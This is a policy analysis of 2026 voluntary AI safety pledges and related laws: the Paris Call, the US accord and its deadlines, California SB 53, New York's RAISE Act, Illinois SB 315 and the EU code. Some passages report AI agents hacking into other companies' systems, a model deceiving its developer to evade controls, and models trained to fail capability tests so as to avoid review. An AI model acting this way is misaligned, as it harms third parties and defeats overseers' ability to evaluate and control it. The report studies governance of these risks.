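Macron's account of the meeting, which he posted the same day, is the closest thing to a reply from the sponsors, although it came before the criticism. The three priorities he listed were better independent and public evaluation, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. He described the aim as progress for all, with safety guaranteed by everyone's commitment. That is a general defence of voluntary promises, and it doesn't explain why these ones have no dates or limits. He also wrote that he had obtained commitments "from all", which is an overstatement, since Bessent took part and the United States did not sign.

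The Call adds to the Seoul commitments without replacing them, so companies that promised thresholds in 2024 are still honour-bound to keep that promise. This is a better defence, but a limited one, because only five of the ten companies that signed the Call had also signed in Seoul: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Mistral AI never published a framework, and METR found no capability thresholds in Cohere's. That leaves three of the ten with published thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

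Some of the others may not need them. Synthesia makes videos with AI presenters, and Hugging Face mainly runs a platform where people share models. But the Call's promises are addressed to "developers of frontier models", and the Call doesn't specify which signatories that covers.

### Who signed the Paris Call

Different sources gave different lists within about a day of the meeting.

| Source and date | Governments | Companies | Other groups |
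|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian government, 9 November | 6: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | 10: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Domyn | 4: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri |
| Dutch government, morning of 10 November | 9: the same six plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom | 9: the same without Sakana AI | None listed |
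| Élysée list, as Technomedia described it on 10 November | 12, including Kenya but not Japan or the United Kingdom | 10 | 7 |
| Stanciuc, evening of 10 November | 6: the same as Canada's | 10: the same as Canada's | LawZero and others |

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes the statement as open to new endorsements, so the number of governments could have grown from six to twelve by the next day. Stanciuc probably used the earlier list, which would explain part of the difference.

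Sources disagree on whether Britain and Japan signed. The Dutch page lists both as having signed on 9 November, but Technomedia reports that both took part in the meeting and were missing from the host's list a day later, so late signing does not explain the discrepancy. The host is in the best position to know who signed, but Technomedia's account of its list is second-hand, so the British and Japanese signatures are best treated as unconfirmed. Sakana AI probably signed, since the Canadian list and Stanciuc both include it and only the Dutch list omits it.

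The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI appear on none of these lists, although Google DeepMind and Meta had both attended the Evian lunch.

Eight of the ten companies that signed had been at that lunch, all but Hugging Face and Microsoft. Attendance explains the odd mix of signatories much better than any ranking of developers by capability. The French government had already invited these companies once, largely because each G7 country wanted one of its own to attend.

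### Dumfries House and the plan for Manchester

Companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the Dumfries House Principles in early December 2026, about two months after King Charles III invited companies and others to Dumfries House, in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

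The ten principles mainly aim to protect the environment and make sure that AI serves people. Under them, developers will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", and humans will stay in control. Other principles concern prudence, fairness and human dignity. The King said the talks had involved "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement".

It's hard to see what the Dumfries principles would require a company to do differently. The text, as LaCasse describes it, leaves human control as an aim, whereas the Paris Call turns it into a mechanism that an engineer could build and an auditor could test. LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Their emphasis on the environment is closer to the Paris statement of 2025 than to anything companies promised in Seoul.

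The principles attracted Google, which had stayed out of the Paris Call. Google DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis welcomed them and said people should not risk ceding control to AI.

The British government has a separate and more ambitious plan. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The G20 is a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) had reported at least three weeks earlier, on the day of the Paris Call, that London wanted to take international AI norms to the G20.

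The Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The first three overlap heavily with the Paris Call. The announced subjects do not include risk thresholds, although Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit where companies promised to set them.

### Why some promises survive and others do not

The hosts' priorities shaped much of what these processes produced. Britain wanted to discuss severe risks in 2023, and its request for safety policies became the Seoul commitments. India wanted models that work in more languages, and companies promised to test for that. The King has campaigned on the environment for decades, and protecting it became a main goal of the principles he helped bring about.

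But a host's priorities can change. Macron hosted both the February 2025 summit, where "safe" was one of seven adjectives for AI, and the meeting that produced the Paris Call. Events between the two probably shaped the Call more than any settled French position did. By November 2026, frontier models had become a serious cybersecurity concern, and the US government had shown that it could cut off everyone's access to two of them. The Call's first sentence aims for AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", which seems to respond to both problems.

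Hosts also want many signatures, which usually makes a text vaguer. The 2025 statement attracted about 60 signatories by avoiding almost any commitment that a government or company could break. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reports that dozens of countries signed a different French declaration on 10 November 2026, the day after the Paris Call. That declaration was about protecting children from unsafe AI, which few governments want to be seen refusing to support.

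The Paris Call's lack of thresholds is more likely due to the mix of companies, because a clause on thresholds would have required most of the ten to write a policy they did not have. The number of governments can't explain it, since at most a dozen or so signed.

Companies do not always sign the vaguest text. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined the US accord of September 2026, which soon acquired deadlines, but none signed the Paris Call, which has no deadlines. They may care less about the wording than about which government is asking.

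The third influence is that the AI summits have no permanent secretariat. Each host drafts with its own officials and decides which earlier texts to mention, and nobody is responsible for reporting on what happened to the previous promises. No official had to explain why two summits passed without the shared thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul.

Promises have lasted better where an organisation with its own staff took them up. The OECD's questionnaire covers the Seoul thresholds and both New Delhi promises, whereas the Paris Call contains none of the three. In another example, ten government testing bodies built on a statement from the Seoul summit by launching the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) in San Francisco. The network has since been renamed, and the Paris Call gives it a role in making evaluations comparable.

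Having staff does not guarantee that commitments are carried over, since the OECD also left out the promise to halt. But staff do handle basic tasks, such as keeping one correct copy of a text. The signatories of the Paris Call had published differing copies within a day. Besides the conflicting lists, the French and Dutch copies, but not the Canadian one, include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results. Canada seems to have posted its version about an hour before the Élysée did, so the word may have been added late and not passed on to Ottawa.

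## How the 2026 US accord got deadlines after it was signed

The US accord, officially the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, had no deadlines when six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the companies agreed with a White House task force to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their safety controls by the end of January. The Paris Call and the White House pledges of 2023 have no deadlines, but the Seoul commitments had one from the start.

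### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting leading AI executives.

Most of the order is about defending computer networks, but its third section deals with frontier models. It gave officials 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

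Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The two sides would then choose "trusted partners", who would receive the model early to strengthen their defences. The public might wait longer than 30 days, because that period comes before the release to these partners.

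The governments in Seoul had let each company set its own thresholds. The NSA's threshold is instead set by a government, but it covers only hacking. A model that reaches it becomes eligible for a voluntary review, but the order doesn't require the developer to add safeguards or halt. The order also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing.

### The framework that the government kept private

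The White House presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August. The companies agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

Outsiders know about the framework from leaks. It reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but one of Nolan's sources said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers are to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, and even the developer's staff may have limited access. The limit on staff access could be important because companies often use their models internally before anyone outside has checked them.

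The framework appears not to cover models with openly published weights, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most. American developers of open models worry instead that customers may prefer closed models that look government-approved.

Even the timing of government access is uncertain. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) describes access at least 30 days before public release, whereas the order and Nolan both describe access up to 30 days before. A company that gave the government access one week before release would satisfy only the "up to 30 days" version.

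OpenAI's Chris Lehane had hoped for "defined criteria, timelines" and a process that let companies release models quickly. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". The day after the meeting, De Mooy (2026) criticised the framework in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. The groups ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules.

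Keeping part of the framework secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions in a hacking test could train its model to fail them and so avoid the review. The groups accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions. But the need for some secrecy doesn't justify hiding how the review works or what kinds of model it covers.

The secrecy also weakens the framework as a voluntary commitment. If a company submits a weaker version of its model or releases the model before the review ends, outsiders have no text to compare its actions with, so the company risks little embarrassment.

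Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had nearly the opposite worry. He called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", although the order does not authorise compulsory licences. He has a point. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the US government made Anthropic suspend two frontier models, so developers may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

### Who signed in September, and who did not

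The accord was written quickly. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly pitched it at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Xi had visited Washington only the week before the signing (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Companies influenced the 2023 and Seoul texts through their existing policies, but this time, if the reports are right, the head of one signatory wrote the first draft.

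Zuckerberg signed for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Trump signed too. Later documents list SpaceX instead of xAI because xAI is now part of SpaceX.

Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Their reasons are unclear. They probably don't object to voluntary promises in general, since both had signed the 2023 pledges and the Seoul commitments, and Microsoft signed the Paris Call six weeks later. Both have also published safety frameworks for severe risks, so it would be hard for them to argue that an accord on frontier models is irrelevant to them.

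Recent hacking by AI agents and public concern about AI gave the companies an obvious reason to promise something. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Meta had disclosed a similar breach in August, so three of the six signatories had recently admitted to one. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

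### The four commitments

Free Press Journal quotes much of the accord. Each company promised to:

1. Implement "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers want) during training and deployment. These controls are to cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
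2. Empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. Give an independent committee of its board of directors the job of overseeing all this and receiving reports from the teams and auditors.

The structure resembles how large companies check their financial controls. One group runs the controls, auditors test them, and both report to the board. This makes it harder for a manager to hide a problem, because the auditors can report it directly to the board committee.

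The phrase "as intended" is a weakness because the four commitments don't require auditors to judge whether a company's controls are good enough. The Straits Times describes the auditors as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended, but in the text that Free Press Journal quotes, they assess the controls. If a company intends to check its models for dangerous hacking skills once a year, an auditor could confirm that it does so and give it a clean report, even if once a year is far too seldom.

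Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but a constitution usually says who can enforce it, and Duball notes that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism for the accord. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could act when people use AI for harm. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices and would be a natural agency to pursue a company that lied about keeping a public promise.

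### The dates added in December

On the day of the signing, Trump said that a committee of about ten people might oversee the arrangement. The job went to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). At the same meeting, it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

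The task force met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House published the resulting commitments on X that evening. The first two columns below follow Stan's summary of those commitments.

| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether an existing team counts |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, when the audit must finish and who sees the results |
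| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be fully working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | How strict the standards must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have the independent board committee meet and check whether the company is keeping its promises | What happens if the committee does not meet or finds a breach |

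The wording is firmer for some of these measures than for others. In the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet, but they "committed to" the minimum standards. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, applies "will aim" to all the measures, which makes the statement sound weaker than it is.

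The order of the deadlines is a bigger problem. Companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards for the auditors to check. The board committees should meet by the day the standards are due, so they may have no audit results to discuss. Hiring auditors early makes sense if they help the companies prepare, but the first board reviews will probably be about whether the arrangements exist, and it will take longer to learn whether they work.

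The December statement is also vague about which areas the controls should cover. The accord gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples, while the statement refers to "critical areas", which Faisal says remain undefined. Faisal also reports that the companies promised roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks, so those two areas seem fairly likely to be covered, but chemical threats are less certain.

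Audit results go to the board committee, and the reported terms do not require a company to publish them or share them with the government. The roadmap is the only item that a company has to announce, so on 1 January anyone will be able to see which of the six have published one. A company could hire an auditor or hold a board meeting without telling the public, and outsiders would then have to take its word that it had met the deadline.

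There is no penalty for missing a deadline. The task force could complain publicly or call another meeting, and the December meeting suggests that it is willing to follow up. But if its 120 days began on 15 October, they run out in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the last deadline. After that, someone else may have to follow up with a company whose audit is late.

### Comparison with the earlier pledges

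The accord appears to start afresh. The passages quoted by Free Press Journal, Rugaber and colleagues and The Straits Times mention neither the 2023 pledges nor the Seoul commitments, and reuse none of their distinctive wording. This is not surprising, since the 2023 pledges were President Biden's and Trump boasts in his June order of cutting "the bureaucratic constraints that the prior administration placed on America's AI developers".

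The accord's substance is less new. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had previously promised to. All six had signed the Seoul commitments, and all but xAI had signed the 2023 pledges.

| Subject | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | US accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to check models | Before major public releases | Before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | During training and deployment |
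| Outside scrutiny | Independent experts help with red teaming | Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | An external auditor or evaluator checks the controls |
| Company governance | More power for trust and safety staff | Roles, responsibilities and resources | Internal team and independent board committee |
| Thresholds and halting | None | Both | Neither, in the four commitments |
| Publication | Report on each significant new model | Safety framework | Reports to the board; a public roadmap added in December |
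| Model weights | Specific security measures | In a list of existing best practices | Not among the four commitments |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 | Added nine weeks after signing |

The clearest gain is that companies that signed the accord must bring in an outside auditor, whereas Seoul signatories could leave outsiders out entirely. The board committee is also new. It gives a small group of directors a duty to ask about safety, which will make it harder for them to claim later that nobody told them about a problem.

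The main loss is the promise to halt. Under the accord, a company must fix problems, but it doesn't have to stop developing a model that it cannot make safe. Signatories can still choose to stop. OpenAI chose to halt the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model". But the accord gives no one else grounds to demand that OpenAI halt again.

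The accord doesn't cancel the older promises. The 2023 pledges last until regulations replace them, and a voluntary accord is not a regulation. The Seoul commitments also still apply. An auditor could therefore use a company's published safety framework as the statement of what the company "intended", which would partly fix the weakness in the accord's wording. The companies would have to agree to this, because the accord doesn't specify which standard to use.

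The new arrangement reuses one body from 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, which is the industry's group for safety practices. According to Faisal, the task force will communicate with the companies through the forum. Microsoft and Amazon are members, so they may be close to the discussions about an accord they did not sign.

### Arguments for and against the accord

The best argument for the accord is its speed. Congress was at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier report by a House task force. The accord was signed within days of being pitched and had a schedule nine weeks later. Changing a law usually takes much longer, and the companies' recent hacking incidents had shown that some of the problems needed to be addressed sooner.

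Supporters also see the accord as a base to build on. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start," and the December dates partly support him. The accord says it may make sense "to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. If the six companies publish their standards, legislators will have six working examples to compare. Shri Narayanan, a professor of engineering at the University of Southern California, thought the accord's intention balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. Londono was also broadly positive, though he wrote that questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

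Critics doubt that companies will police themselves when doing so is expensive. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. An auditor's report doesn't change that race, because a company that delays a model to fix a flaw still bears the cost and may lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

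The government's position makes enforcement seem even less likely. On the day of the signing, Trump promised not to support "guardrails" or other limits on AI development. The Straits Times also reports that some of the biggest personal donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, came from people who run or invest in AI companies. Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife gave the committee $25 million. The donations give critics reason to doubt that the White House would publicly shame a signatory that missed a deadline, though they don't prove that the money bought lenient treatment.

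The critics also complain that the accord may take the place of legislation. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose. The accord did not cause the impasse in Congress, where several bills on frontier AI are still pending, but opponents of those bills can now argue that the companies already have auditors and deadlines. That argument will be much weaker if the companies have little to show by the deadlines. After signing, Amodei said that how to address the technology's risks "is still under discussion".

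## How laws take up the voluntary pledges

The US accord of September 2026 leaves legislation to Congress, but other officials and lawmakers had already built on the older pledges. President Biden ordered developers to give the government the results of their safety tests. California, New York and Illinois passed laws requiring large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union lets companies use a voluntary code to show that they comply with its AI Act. Biden's order is the only one of these measures that is no longer in force, and the only one that did not rest on a new law.

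### Biden's order on safety test results

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the day the G7 published its code. Section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to make developers of the most powerful models report:

- their training activities, and how they protected the training process from attack
- who held the model weights, and how they protected them
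- the results of red teaming, and what they had done in response

Until officials settled on a better definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

Section 4.2 of the executive order closely follows the pledges without naming them. It lists tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The red-teaming commitment of July 2023 covers the same four subjects in the same sequence, though it also includes chemical and radiological weapons and societal harms. The overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence, since the same White House produced both texts within about three months. The order does mention the pledges in its foreign policy section, which directs officials to encourage other countries to support similar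 voluntary commitments.

The order imposed a duty to report, which is weaker than a duty to act. Until the government issued guidance on testing, a company had to hand over the results of "any red-team testing" it had done on the listed subjects, so a company that had done none would have had almost nothing to send. Companies also had to describe how they protected their model weights, but section 4.2 set no minimum level of protection. The order still went further than the pledges, which let each company decide how much to publish about its tests.

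The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, describes as a Cold War-era law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. By using it, Biden did not have to ask Congress for a new law. In September 2024 the Commerce Department tried to make the reporting regular through a proposal from its Bureau of Industry and Security, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have had to report every quarter, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

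Avoiding Congress also made the order easy to cancel. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as The White House (2025) later confirmed in a letter to the Speaker of the House. The revocation ended the instruction to collect test results and removed one of the two main legal supports for the proposed rule on quarterly reports. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, treated the future of other projects begun under the order as an open question.

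The US AI Safety Institute outlasted the order. It had a separate legal foundation, according to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*, and it continues as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers let CAISI evaluate models before release, and this testing outlived the compulsory reporting because it is voluntary. The order's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations also survives in all three state laws.

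According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Trump's June 2026 order returned to the voluntary approach, although some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's order.

### State laws that make companies follow their own frameworks

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models by state senator Scott Wiener, and asked a group of experts for recommendations. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their report. An analysis for the California Legislature describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, with "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

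The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model above the 10²⁶ limit. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, shows that each must publish, implement and comply with a framework on ten subjects. They include capability thresholds, safeguards, decisions to release a model, the use of outside assessors, security for model weights, and risks from models that the company uses internally. The developer must also:

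- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators
- send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
- avoid false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework

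California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. This is the biggest change from the Seoul commitments, under which a company that ignored its framework risked only embarrassment.

In SB 53's findings, the legislators acknowledged that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but said that not all of them were reporting enough to protect the public. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, says the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". The findings mention neither the White House nor Seoul, but it was in the Seoul commitments that companies promised to publish frameworks.

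New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of its sponsors, said the bill largely sought to replicate the commitments companies had made under Biden and in Seoul, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. He later said that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law", as quoted in TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*.

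New York's RAISE Act was heavily amended before it could take effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amendments also removed a ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the closest any of these state laws came to Seoul's promise to halt.

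The new text that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January mostly matches California's, including the finding on voluntary frameworks. New York is stricter in a few places. Developers must describe their practices "in detail" and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial services department can write further rules, so the law could become stricter without another vote.

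The third law is Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. On 3 September 2026, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) described themselves as the lawmakers behind the "three strongest" state laws on frontier AI. The statement does not name the laws, but Senator Scott Wiener's office identified them in a press release as SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law on safety auditors.

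Illinois was the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. Auditors can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of their report within 30 days of receiving it. The US accord, as reported, does not require this.

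The Illinois bill has no opening findings, so it does not name the pledges as a source. They reached it indirectly, through the laws of California and New York. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as modelled substantially on those two.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
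| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits and some other duties a year later |
| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
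| Findings mention voluntary frameworks | Yes | Yes | No findings |

So far, only the Californian law is in force. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding them generally takes an act of Congress.

### What the state laws leave to the companies

All three states let each company choose its own thresholds. A company with a strict framework has more ways to break the law than one with lax thresholds, so the laws give companies a reason to promise less. Companies can also split their promises between two documents, as Anthropic did when it published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The attorney general can probably enforce only the SB 53 framework, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may also cover the Responsible Scaling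 Policy.

Companies can also rewrite a framework. They must publish any important change, with a justification, but have 30 days to do so. This is firmer than Seoul's request for an explanation, because a company that gives no justification can be fined. But a bad justification still seems to satisfy the law, and nobody has to approve the change. In May 2026 Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's senate sponsor, introduced a bill to set minimum standards for frameworks, and the New York State Senate (2026) sent it to committee. The bill would address the problem more directly than any of the three existing laws.

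The fines are small. California's maximum for one violation is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework, and a far smaller share for Google or Microsoft. A finding that a company broke its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine.

To enforce SB 53, California's attorney general would first have to learn of a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers who work on the risks the law covers. Illinois's audits address the problem more fully, but they don't start until 2028.

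The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. The theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Most other incidents count only if someone is hurt or the damage is catastrophic, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in losses. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls can count without causing harm, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The cases disclosed in 2026, in which AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, would probably not have counted unless they involved this kind of deception. A company could keep a similar case quiet without breaking the incident-reporting rule.

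### The EU code as a way to show compliance

The EU uses a voluntary document differently. The AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. These duties are broad, so developers could be unsure how to meet them. Under Article 55(2), they can rely on the Code of Practice of July 2025 to show compliance. Zhang and colleagues explain that a company that doesn't sign the code must show compliance by other means.

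The code's safety chapter closely resembles the Seoul commitments but has more detail. Signatories write a safety framework before they put a model on the market, and divide risks into tiers based on what the model can do. At least one tier must describe capabilities that no current model has. Signatories also estimate when they might build a model that exceeds the highest tier, so that the authorities can prepare. They have two days to report incidents that seriously disrupt critical infrastructure, and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

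The code also keeps a version of the promise to halt, which the American state laws leave out. Signatories should go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. As in the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to share its framework with the EU's AI Office, which can question those criteria.

The pledges' influence on the EU code is harder to establish than their influence in California. The AI Act requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when codes are drawn up, but does not name any. The code closely resembles the Seoul commitments, and several of the companies consulted on the code already had frameworks of their own, so some borrowing is very likely. This evidence is still weaker than a legislative finding or Bores's account of his own bill.

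Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta had made both the White House and Seoul pledges, so its support for voluntary promises evidently did not extend to one that regulators would use to judge it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

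The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's powers to enforce them, including with fines, began only a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before the duties began comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a large company risks a much larger fine in the EU than in California.

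California gives the public more to read, however. Wiener's office pointed out that European companies' safety plans go privately to a government agency, whereas SB 53 requires less detailed documents that anyone can see. EU officials may therefore be able to spot a weak framework that readers of California's documents would miss, but the public may never hear about it.

### Whether these laws have ended the 2023 pledges

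The companies that signed the White House commitments said they would keep them until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act are the obvious candidates for such regulations, because both are in force and apply to most of the leading signatories.

SB 53 addresses the voluntary pledges on risk assessments, public reports and the security of model weights, and its incident reports overlap with the pledge to share information. It doesn't cover rewards for outsiders who find flaws, the marking of AI-generated content, research on bias and privacy, or the use of AI against society's greatest challenges, such as cancer and climate change. The AI Act is broader and includes rules on marking content, but it doesn't require companies to offer those rewards or work on those challenges either.

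Neither law therefore seems to cover enough to end all eight commitments. The New York and Illinois laws will not change this in January, since they cover much the same subjects as California's. A company could argue that the clause applies to each promise separately, so that SB 53 has replaced the promise to publish reports. But the pledges treat the eight commitments as a set and were written in the expectation of federal rules, which still do not exist.

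OpenAI, at least, does not seem to think the pledges have lapsed. In June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect, it published a proposal for a federal law, and the proposal lists the White House commitments among the existing "building blocks" of frontier safety. Khan (2026) reproduces the proposal with comments in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. This is one company's passing reference, but a company that wanted to escape its promises would probably have described them differently.

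### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the news site Transformer. The proposals, none of which has passed, are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Schiff's bill would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm to others from their models' unintended actions.

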